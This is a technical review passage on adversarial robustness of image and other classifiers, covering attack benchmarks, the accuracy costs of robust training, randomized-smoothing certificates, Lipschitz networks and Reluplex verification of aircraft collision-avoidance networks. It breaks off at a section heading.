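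Measured robustness can still depend heavily on the choice of attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD for one training method, but 42.43% under AutoAttack. In a test set of 10,000 images, PGD alone would overstate the number of robustly classified images by nearly 900. In the same experiments, networks trained against a single large gradient step, which takes much less computation than PGD, classified 84.89% of unaltered images correctly but none under AutoAttack.

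RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests submitted networks with AutoAttack under a stated perturbation set and records any lower accuracy found by another attack. In April 2026 it listed the network of Mądry and colleagues at 87.14% accuracy on unaltered images and 44.04% under attack, within two points of the 2017 figures. Few other early defences held up as well against later attacks. Four entries classify about 90% of unaltered images correctly but score below 2% under attack.

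*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the method behind the first-place network, which scores 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack. The runner-up, MeanSparse, adds an operation to this network that flattens small variations in its internal features. MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack alone, and *VanillaBench*, which ranks by that figure, lists it as the most robust. But an attack using the gradient substitution of Athalye and colleagues lowered its score to 73.10%. Both 73.71% and 73.10% are upper bounds, so they do not show which network is more robust.

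Accuracy under AutoAttack can still overstate robustness. Talluri cites a later attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. Only a guarantee that holds against every attack removes this uncertainty, and networks with such guarantees have so far been much less accurate on this benchmark. One small network on the leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, almost equal to its 32.64% under attack, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

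A leaderboard entry is more useful to a forum than a developer's own test because it gives the permitted change, the test images and the attack. RobustBench also provides many of the networks for download, so a sceptic can repeat the test and try a stronger attack. Developers face a mild consequence, since a successful new attack lowers their published score. But a score of 73.71% means only that no known attack has pushed it lower on these test images. If a dispute concerns one particular photograph, the forum can have somebody attack the network on that photograph. A successful attack would prove that the network was not locally robust there, but it might not be robust even if the attack failed.

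### The cost in accuracy, data and computing

The top-ranked network misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 unaltered test images, while the best ordinary network in *VanillaBench* misclassifies 50. On average, 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks were 12.0 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than that ordinary network, and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The ten most robust were 5.85 points less accurate than the best ordinary network.

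The apparent loss of accuracy from robust training can vary by a factor of three depending on the baseline. One robust network from 2023 scores 93.25% on unaltered images, which is 6.25 points below the best ordinary network but only 2.1 points below the baseline in *VanillaBench*. That baseline is a smaller network of related design, used because nobody has published the accuracy of the exact design under ordinary training. Even 2.1 points may understate the loss, since the robust network learned from 50 million extra synthetic images. A developer who reports a small loss should have to say which network the comparison uses and what data each network was trained on.

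Training against perturbations lowers accuracy on unaltered images more when the task is harder. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the top entry on RobustBench scores 75.22% on unaltered images and 42.66% under attack, while the best ordinary network scores 96.08% on unaltered images.

Training a robust network also takes far more data and computation than ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic pictures, 6,000 times the number of real training photographs, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Each training step took nine times as much computation as an ordinary one because it included a ten-step PGD search for the worst change.

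To test whether still more computing would solve the problem, they trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million images and fitted curves to the results. The curves predict that accuracy under attack will rise slowly and level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024.

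The test may partly explain the predicted ceiling. In a small experiment, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people pictures that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. They estimate that people would also score only about 90% on the full attacked test, because some altered pictures no longer fit their original labels. For example, people no longer saw a horse in one picture labelled "horse". Robust accuracy counts a network as wrong if it agrees with people about such a picture.

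This result weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that the data permit a perfectly robust classifier. They measured how far apart real photographs are, but that separation does not ensure that every picture altered by at most ε still looks like its original class.

People's mistakes do not explain the whole gap, since 74% is still well short of 90%. Salvatore and colleagues find a deeper difference between networks and human vision. They started from random noise and used gradients to change it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these pictures varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas real photographs of a class vary along roughly 20. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones confidently classified a narrower range of pictures. Even the most robust network's range was still vastly wider than a person's would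 be, so withstanding attacks near real photographs does not mean that a network recognises objects as people do.

Results on language models are more encouraging about how much computing adversarial training needs. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) applied it to spam classifiers, aiming to cut the attack's success rate to 10% or less while losing no more than two points of ordinary accuracy. Larger models reached this target with less extra computing, measured as a share of what their original training had used. But they had to train against the strong attack used in the test. No model of any size reached the target after training against a weaker attack that tries random words or word fragments.

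### Changes outside the tested set

The spam classifiers failed because the attack in testing was stronger than the one in training. An image classifier can fail in a similar way when an image changes in a way that its perturbation set doesn't include. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel makes almost no difference to a person, but at a sharp edge between black and white it changes a colour value by 255, about 32 times the permitted 8. Brightening the whole picture by 9 steps also falls outside the set. A score of 73.71% under AutoAttack therefore does not measure robustness to either change.

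Some networks generalise a little beyond the changes they were trained on. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks did as well or better when the changes were smaller than those used in training, and that their network for handwritten digits also resisted attacks under a different measure of distance. But the digit network's accuracy dropped sharply when the changes were slightly larger than in training. Athalye and colleagues warn that training only on ℓ∞ changes gives limited robustness under other distances. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that leading models remain vulnerable to shifts and rotations.

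An average over several kinds of perturbation can hide poor accuracy on one of them. When Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 networks, their average accuracy across several kinds was 23.5 points higher than their accuracy against the worst kind. Talluri also cites MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the tester could pick the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing. That result depends partly on how strong the strongest attacks were, but it shows why a forum needs to know which perturbations a robustness score covers. The forum should also ask why the developer chose them, since a network can score highly on perturbations that its users will never see.

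### Robustness and the cost of recourse

A person whom a classifier has turned down may want a small change that alters the output, which is what local robustness rules out. Researchers use *recourse* for a change that a person could make to get a favourable decision. For example, a lender might tell a refused applicant, "You would have been approved with €4,000 more income." This explains the decision and gives the applicant something to act on.

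Suppose a lender scales incomes of €0 to €100,000 to the range 0 to 1. If its model is locally robust around a refused applicant at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05, no rise of €5,000 or less can turn the refusal into an approval, even combined with changes of up to 0.05 in every other feature. At a radius of 0.2, a rise of €20,000 would not be enough. This follows from the definition of local robustness, whatever the training method.

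*On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations* (Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) measured the effect in trained models. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu, 2023) responded to an earlier version of that paper by testing whether other forms of adversarial training avoid the effect.

| | Krishna and colleagues | Hardy and colleagues |
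|---|---|---|
| Data | German Credit, Adult (census incomes), COMPAS (bail) | Adult, HELOC and Give Me Some Credit (both credit) |
| Models | Logistic regression and neural networks | Neural networks with three small hidden layers |
| Robust training | Same radius for everyone, up to 0.3 | Same radius for everyone, up to 0.2; adaptive radii; maximum margin |
| Cost of recourse | Rises with the radius | Rises with a shared radius, less with adaptive radii, hardly at all with maximum margin |

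Both teams used the same three algorithms to search for recourse and measured the distance between the person's original features and the suggested ones. Krishna and colleagues also measured how often a suggested change actually produced the favourable outcome. On average, this share fell to zero for models trained with a radius above 0.2. The search had limited computing resources, so successful changes may still have existed. Their theorems bound how much the distance can differ between ordinary and robust models, but the evidence that it is larger for robust models comes from the experiments.

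The adaptive method gives each training example its own radius, which grows when an attack on that example fails and shrinks when one succeeds. People close to the boundary between approval and refusal therefore get small radii. The method reduced accuracy on two of the three datasets, about as much as a shared radius between 0.05 and 0.1 did. Maximum-margin training pushes the boundary away from correctly classified examples, up to a set distance. It preserved ordinary accuracy and kept the cost of recourse close to that of an ordinary model.

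The two studies are consistent, since Hardy and colleagues also found that a shared radius makes recourse harder. Adaptive training cannot remove the conflict between recourse and robustness for an individual. If an applicant could win approval by changing one feature by 0.03, the decision is not locally robust at 0.05. Adaptive training keeps recourse easy for that applicant by giving up robustness for that decision. Accordingly, models trained with a shared radius withstood more attacks within that radius, while maximum-margin training brought smaller gains.

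Hardy and colleagues were surprised that maximum-margin training improved robustness without raising the cost of recourse. One possible explanation is that they measured attacks on everyone in the test set but recourse only for people with unfavourable outcomes. A model could become more robust for approved applicants while changing little for refused ones.

Easy recourse is not always good for the applicant, either. Hardy and colleagues point out that a small change may get an applicant approved without making them any more likely to repay, which leaves both borrower and lender worse off. Adaptive training did better here too, as its suggestions lay closer to real people with favourable outcomes than those from models with a shared radius.

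Distance is a crude measure of how hard recourse is for a person. It treats equal steps on the income and working-hours scales as equally hard, and neither team asked people what they could realistically change. The Adult dataset, the only one both teams used, is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, which is not a decision anyone would contest.

Contesting a decision also differs from seeking recourse. An applicant who contests a refusal argues that it was wrong on the facts as they stood, perhaps because the lender recorded an income €3,000 too low. If the model is locally robust at a radius of €5,000, correcting the record will not change its output. The lender can then show that the refusal did not depend on the clerical error, but it still has to justify refusing someone with the applicant's actual income.

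## An ImageNet classifier with a statistical certificate

A certificate holds for every change to one input within a stated radius, whatever attack produces the change. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) produced certificates for networks large enough to classify ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes. The method works on any classifier and doesn't require access to its weights. But each certificate applies to a modified, less accurate version of the classifier and has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

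### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing starts with an ordinary network f, the base classifier, and builds a smoothed classifier g from it. To classify a picture x, g adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, passes the noisy copy to f, and repeats this with fresh noise. The output is the class that f returns most often:

g(x) = the class c with the largest Pr[f(x + e) = c], for e drawn from N(0, σ²I).

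Let pA be the probability of the most common class and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same output at every point whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, but the theorem also holds with a lower bound in place of pA and an upper bound in place of pB. Suppose σ = 0.5, pA is at least 0.99 and pB is at most 0.01. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or 1.16.

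Colour values here run from 0 to 1, so a change of length 1 could take one value from its minimum to its maximum, or move a thousand values by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The noise is far larger, with a typical length of 194 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels at σ = 0.5, so it masks the small changes that the certificate covers.

### Why the radius holds

Suppose an attacker moves the picture by a vector δ. The noisy copies scatter around x + δ instead of x, and f may return class A less often. We know only that f returns A for at least a fraction pA of the copies around x, so in the proof we look for the worst f that fits this description.

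Imagine an opponent who designs f. Around x, the opponent may give other classes a total probability of 1 − pA. To do the most damage around x + δ, the opponent should spend this allowance on the points that the shift makes most likely relative to before. At a point z, the ratio of the new density to the old one is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − |δ|²/(2σ²) ).

This ratio grows as z moves in the direction of δ and stays constant in every perpendicular direction. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and returns another class for everything beyond it.

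If a fraction pA of the original copies fall on A's side, the boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. Moving the picture towards the boundary by |δ| lowers A's share of the vote to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |δ|/σ). By the same argument, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + |δ|/σ). Class A stays ahead until these two shares are equal, and solving for |δ| gives R. In the example, a change of length 1 leaves A with at least 62.8% of the vote and the runner-up with at most 37.2%. At a length of 1.16, both may reach 50%. Because the flat boundary attains these limits exactly, pA and pB alone are not enough to certify a larger radius.

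Ford and colleagues used the same geometry to estimate the distance to an ordinary network's nearest error, but their estimate could be far too high for a single picture. Smoothing turns the estimate into a guarantee by changing the classifier. f can still misclassify images in a small region close to the picture, but few of the noisy copies land there, so those errors cannot change the result of the vote.

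### Estimating the vote from samples

To certify a picture, Cohen and colleagues first guess the winning class from 100 noisy copies. They then count how often f returns that class on 100,000 new noisy copies, compute a lower confidence bound on pA from the count, and use one minus this bound for pB. The radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(pA). The procedure abstains if the lower bound is one half or less.

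Suppose 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree. The lower bound on pA at 99.9% confidence is then 0.989, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.145. If all 100,000 agree, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is 1.91. No picture can get a larger radius with these settings, even if f returns the same class for every input. Using a million copies would raise the maximum only to 2.17.

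The 99.9% refers to the randomness of the noise, not to a population of photographs. For any given picture, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which the output of g changes. A patient can therefore rely on this guarantee for their own photograph, unlike the skin-cancer classifier's 94% average accuracy.

A forum that distrusts the developer can draw its own noise and repeat the count. It only has to run f on pictures of its choice, so it doesn't need the weights, as it would for a gradient attack. It does need to know that f and σ are the same ones that produced the disputed answer. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it is worthless if the developer deployed the base classifier on its own.

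Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a graphics card in 2019, while a vote among 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. A service could use the quick vote routinely and compute a certificate only when somebody disputes an answer. But the quick vote abstained on 12% of pictures, compared with 1% for a vote among 10,000 copies. An attacker can also alter a picture so that the two leading classes are nearly tied, which makes abstention likely even inside the certified radius.

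### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Unlike accuracy under attack, it cannot overestimate robust accuracy on the test inputs, except through rare sampling errors.

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images classifies noisy ones badly. More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. Accuracy on unaltered images was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

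Most of the improvement since then has come from removing the noise before classification. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put a diffusion model, a network trained to remove Gaussian noise from pictures, in front of a standard classifier. The theorem holds for any f, so it covers the two networks combined, and neither needs retraining. They found that a single denoising step worked better than the hundreds of steps diffusion models use to generate pictures. Accuracy on unaltered photographs rose to 82.8% at the lowest noise level.

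At higher noise levels, the denoiser may restore the wrong details. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for the noise that produced the most misleading restorations and trained the classifier on those restorations. The table gives certified accuracy at the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
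|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% | 29% |
| Test images | 500 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Noisy copies per certificate | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The scores in the last column are uncertain because they come from only 100 test images. A score of 74%, for example, has a 95% interval from about 65% to 83%. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested the earlier method with a classifier trained on randomly denoised pictures. It certified 68 of the images at radius 0.5, six fewer than their own method.

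Cohen and colleagues mistakenly list σ = 0.5 as the best noise level for radius 2. A classifier with that noise level cannot be certified beyond 1.91, so the 19% must belong to σ = 1. This is consistent with the 44% ordinary accuracy that Carlini and colleagues report for σ = 1. A developer who quoted the row as printed would overstate ordinary accuracy by 13 points.

Denoisers still seem to matter in 2026. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% certified accuracy at radius 1.5 without a denoiser, compared with 56% for Hedayatnia and colleagues. It also reports certified accuracy on chest X-rays of 61.9% at radius 0.5 and 41.4% at radius 1, under different noise levels.

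Other recent work tries to reduce the computation that certificates require. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and speeds up certification nearly tenfold. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, go further and train no new network. They use a quick test, such as whether the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold, and set the threshold using unlabelled examples. Certification then takes one run of the network instead of 1,950, although choosing the class still takes another 50.

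The test needs less computation because its guarantee is weaker. Zargarbashi and colleagues limit how often the test approves an answer that an attacker has changed, on average over future inputs. With a limit of 5%, up to 500 of 10,000 inputs could receive a false approval. The limit doesn't apply to any particular person or group, so a developer could excuse each false approval as one of the expected 5%, which they couldn't do with the certificate that needs more computation.

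A forum also has to check that the proof matches the calculation. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) examines AuditVotes, a published scheme that discards some noisy copies before counting votes. AuditVotes calculates its radius from the winner's share of the remaining copies, but its proof requires the probability that a copy both remains and votes for the winner. Drawing fresh noise would not reveal this mistake. Suppose the filter keeps 80% of the copies and 99% of those vote for A. At σ = 0.5, using 0.99 gives a radius of 1.16. The correct probabilities are 0.792 for A and at most 0.008 for any rival, which support a radius of 0.81.

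### Networks that cannot change quickly

Sampling is unnecessary if the network's design limits how fast its scores can change. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance t changes the output by at most Kt. Suppose a network's score for "benign" exceeds its score for "melanoma" by 0.9, and this gap has a Lipschitz constant of 1.5. Then no change to the input shorter than 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 can close the gap. With more than two classes, the certified radius is the smallest of these distances across all the top class's rivals. The calculation takes one run of the network, and the certificate has no sampling error.

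The hard part is finding a small enough K. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid bound for the whole network, but any overestimates multiply too. If the bound for each of 32 layers is 10% too high, the product is too high by a factor of 21, and the certified radius is too small by the same factor. Designers therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without changing the distances between them, so each has a constant of exactly 1.

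Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to take so much computation that these networks stayed small. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) reduced that computation in *LipNeXt*. Each training step in a large network changes the weights only slightly, so they use a few matrix multiplications to approximate the update that preserves orthogonality, and occasionally remove the accumulated error. To combine information from neighbouring parts of a picture, they shift some of its features sideways, up or down. They proved that, when the picture's edges wrap around, the only usual filters applied to one channel at a time that preserve all distances are such shifts, with or without a change of sign.

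LipNeXt, with two billion weights, reaches a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, and 22.4% at radius 1. These results come from two separately trained networks, which correctly classify 57.0% and 41.0% of unaltered images, respectively. The best earlier result at radius 1 was 14.2%, but at the smaller radius an earlier network with 86 million weights, trained with extra synthetic data, had already reached 40.7%.

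Smoothing still certifies many more images. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured 56.1% at radius 0.14 for a smoothed network, and the denoising methods reach 54% to 64% at radius 1. Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is unacceptable where security is critical, and that reducing it takes many more samples. The second claim is too strong, because if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label at σ = 0.5, cutting the chance from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the radius only from 1.91 to 1.82 with no extra samples. Their point about computation is better founded, since LipNeXt can certify every answer as it gives it.

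Small differences between certified accuracies may also be due to chance. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation across networks was 0.057 points for accuracy, but 28.9 points for the share of 100 test images that received a certificate. They list eleven papers, including *LipNeXt*, that report gains of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals. Comparing those gains with this spread exaggerates the problem somewhat, because their networks had no robust training and they measured the largest spread at a radius where the share of certified images was falling quickly. Even so, LipNeXt's lead of half a point at the smaller radius means little without repeated training runs.

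### What a certificate is worth

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers overstate the guarantee when they describe a certified radius as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example. That description assumes that the input is unaltered and the classifier's answer is correct. The certificate establishes only that the predicted class stays the same within the radius. A wrong answer can be just as stable as a correct one, and so can the answer for an image that an attacker has already altered. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of attacks on smoothed classifiers by the radius within which the wrong class is certified.

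As an extreme case, Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 whatever the input. At σ = 0.5, the two-class formula certifies every input at a radius of 0.34, although the classifier is useless. Certified accuracy would usually reveal this, because it counts only correctly classified inputs. On ImageNet, with a thousand equally common classes, the classifier's certified accuracy would be 0.1%.

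The problem also affects useful classifiers. In the ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, smoothing certified 70.1% of images at radius 0.14, but certified accuracy was only 56.1%. The difference, 14% of all images and about one in five of those certified, consists of images with certificates for the wrong class.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends certificates by separating their use in testing from their use after deployment. In testing, certified accuracy at radius ε is a lower bound, subject to sampling error in the test set, on expected accuracy against any attacker who can move inputs by at most ε. This requires that no such change alters the true label.

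A deployed system can be set to answer only when it can certify the input it receives at radius ε. If an attacker moved that input by no more than ε, the original lies inside the certified ball, so the answer is the same as it would have been without the attack. Cullen and colleagues accept this argument for attackers with a known limit. They add that altered inputs may tend to have smaller certified radii, but call this a heuristic without theoretical backing.

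If an attack changes the classifier's output, a valid certificate for the altered picture cannot have a radius larger than the distance the attacker moved it, because the original picture lies at that distance and gets a different output. For example, a picture moved by 0.7 into the wrong class might be certified at radius 0.3, but not at 1. A system that requires a radius of 1 therefore rejects every successful attack of length 1 or less, apart from sampling errors. But an attacker who can move the picture by 3 may push it far enough into the wrong class that the system accepts it.

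The dispute is therefore about whether anyone knows the attacker's limit. Somebody who can edit an image file has no reason to stop at a Euclidean distance of 1. Changing every colour value of an ImageNet photograph by 8 steps, the limit often used for small photographs, moves it a distance of 12.2. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers ignore such limits, but they defend resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement. That is a good reason to keep working on certificates, but it gives a clinic little assurance against tampering.

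Requiring certificates also means refusing many honest users. At radius 0.14, the smoothed classifier tested by Zargarbashi and colleagues would withhold its answer for 30% of ordinary images. Mangal and colleagues hope Lipschitz-bounded training will reduce such refusals. They cite a proof that, whenever the classes are far enough apart, some function is both accurate and robust, and a simple Lipschitz calculation can certify it exactly. The proof doesn't show how to find that function, and LipNeXt's 41.0% ordinary accuracy at the larger radius suggests that nobody is close to finding it for ImageNet.

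Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates may amount to "security theater" if users hear the word "guarantee" and neglect other protections. They also want to restrict access to certificates, because knowing where adversarial examples cannot exist helps an attacker search elsewhere. Secrecy offers little protection against an attacker who has the weights and can compute the certificates. Where secrecy does help, a developer could still show the certificates to a court or auditor in confidence.

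A certificate can rule out tampering as an excuse for a particular wrong answer. Suppose a smoothed classifier labels a photograph of a melanoma "benign", and the developer blames invisible tampering. If the forum certifies the photograph at a radius larger than any change the developer alleges, the classifier would have given the same answer without the tampering, so the developer has to explain the error in some other way.

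### Certificates for text and other data

Certificates now extend beyond image classification, but the perturbation sets remain narrow. An attacker changes text by inserting, deleting or replacing words rather than adding small numbers, so text needs a different perturbation set. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that the set may also have to be reversed when the system checks a received text. If an attacker can insert words, the certificate must cover deletions, because deleting the inserted words restores the original. They present their test, which needs less computation, as a way to bring certificates to language models, for which thousands of runs per input take too much computation. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies language-model classifiers that detect attacks on computer networks. Measured robustness exceeded certified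 accuracy on every dataset, by up to 30 points. The paper attributes the gap to using only 200 noisy copies per certificate, but the attacks came from a different type of model and may have been too weak. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) certifies numerical predictions, such as the angle of a rotated digit. For most of the digits tested, the smallest harmful change found by a search averaged 3.4 times the certified radius. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) covers meaningful changes to pictures, though it tested classification on only 100 photographs of faces. None of these methods can certify a text classifier against every rewording that keeps the meaning, because nobody has precisely defined that set.

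## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks checked by a solver

A few numbers are enough to describe how two aircraft are approaching each other, so engineers can state exactly which encounters a requirement covers and what a classifier must advise in them. Text is harder to specify this way because nobody can list every rewording of a sentence. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten such requirements on neural networks for a collision-avoidance system. Their solver, also called Reluplex, tries either to prove that a network meets a requirement or to find an encounter that violates it. Its proofs concern the network itself and involve no sampling, unlike the statistical certificates for smoothed classifiers.

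### Ten requirements for 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. A prototype set of 45 neural networks does the same job in less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

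Every network has 300 hidden neurons in six layers. Each hidden neuron computes z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, so the system could still give bad advice in encounters between the tested ones.

| Requirement | Networks | Result | Total time |
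|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, undecided for 4 | 4.6 days |
| Same encounters: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| Slower intruder straight ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
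| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Undecided | – |

The other four requirements each concerned a single network, and Reluplex took 5 to 50 hours to prove each one. The counterexample in the fifth row confirmed a disagreement with the original table that simulations had already revealed. Katz and colleagues said retraining would address the disagreement.

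Katz and colleagues treated the 35 failures in the second row differently. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers report that this turned out to be acceptable. That may well be true, but accepting the behavior means relaxing the requirement after seeing the result. An aviation authority deciding whether to approve the system could reasonably ask who made that decision and why the specification had not included the exception.

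An authority would also need to read the formal version of each requirement. One proved requirement, put in words, is that the network advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is sufficiently far away. The formal version applies to only one of the 45 networks and covers only intruders flying in almost exactly the opposite direction, within a range of 0.005 radians, which is less than 0.1% of all headings. The ten requirements do not include a guarantee that the aircraft will not collide. Proving that would require a model of how the aircraft move after each piece of advice, which Katz and colleagues suggest as future work.

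### How the solver searches

Reluplex searches for an encounter that breaks the requirement. If the neurons only computed weighted sums, the network would be a set of linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, could find such an encounter or show that none exists. But each ReLU has two linear pieces: it returns 0 when its input is negative (*inactive*) and returns the input unchanged when it is positive (*active*). Trying every combination of active and inactive states for 300 neurons would mean solving 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, linear problems.

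Reluplex avoids most of these cases by letting a neuron's input and output disagree temporarily and correcting them during the search. It considers a neuron's active and inactive cases separately only after correcting that neuron five times. Often, once it had done this for about 10% of the neurons, the limits on the rest were tight enough to determine whether each was active or inactive. Katz and colleagues also gave five general-purpose solvers eight simple questions, with four hours per question. The best solver answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

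### Correct advice and unchanged advice

Unlike local robustness, the requirements in the table restrict which answers are acceptable. A network that always advised "clear of conflict" would be locally robust everywhere, like the program that outputs "benign" for every photograph, but it would break the third requirement in every encounter that requirement covers.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one network at five arbitrarily chosen encounters. At three of them, no change of up to 0.1 in each input altered the advice. At the other two, Reluplex proved robustness at a radius of 0.025 and found a counterexample at 0.05. The proofs took between one second and four hours.

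A *global* version of the test uses two copies of the network and requires their scores to be close for every pair of nearby inputs. This doubles the number of neurons and extends the search to the whole input space, and Reluplex could complete the test only for small networks.

Engineers could write requirements for ACAS Xu because they knew roughly what it should advise in each type of encounter. Nobody can describe in colour values which photographs show a melanoma, so for image classifiers researchers usually check local robustness instead.

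### Why the problem is hard

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the well-known hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a whole list of clauses such as "A or B or not C".

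Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not C" becomes 1 − C. A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ then becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

A clause in a 3-SAT problem has three terms. It equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. A ReLU network can compute this value for each of n clauses and add the results, with extra neurons forcing each input close to 0 or 1. Its output can reach n only if all the clauses can be true together. An algorithm that quickly settled every question about ReLU networks would therefore also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and nobody knows of an algorithm that does.

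This concerns the worst case, and many real networks are easier to check. But a solver that finds no counterexample usually reports only that the requirement holds, so a forum has to trust the solver.

### Three ways to bound a small network

Later verifiers rely on fast estimates of a network's output and split the problem into cases only where the estimates are too loose. A tiny network shows why they need both. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x). Its output is

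y = a − b + 0.5.

The two neurons always cancel, so y is always 0.5. Suppose the specification requires y to be at least 0.25.

Interval arithmetic tracks the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y = a − b + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The lower limit combines a = 0 with b = 1, which no single x can produce. The method includes this combination because it treats a and b as independent, although both depend on x.

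Linear bounds, as in a method called CROWN, keep x in the calculation. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) lies on or below the line (x + 1)/2 and on or above the line αx, for any α from 0 to 1. Using the lower line for a and the upper line for b gives

y ≥ αx − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (α − ½)x.

With α = ½, the right-hand side is 0 for every x, so y is at least 0. With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound is −0.5, no better than the interval result. No choice of α proves that y is at least 0.25.

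Splitting on the sign of x does prove it. If x is positive or zero, both neurons return x, so y = x − x + 0.5 = 0.5. If x is negative, both return 0, and y is again 0.5. Intervals would fail even after this split, because for x between 0 and 1 they still allow a = 0 together with b = 1.

### Branch and bound in α,β-CROWN

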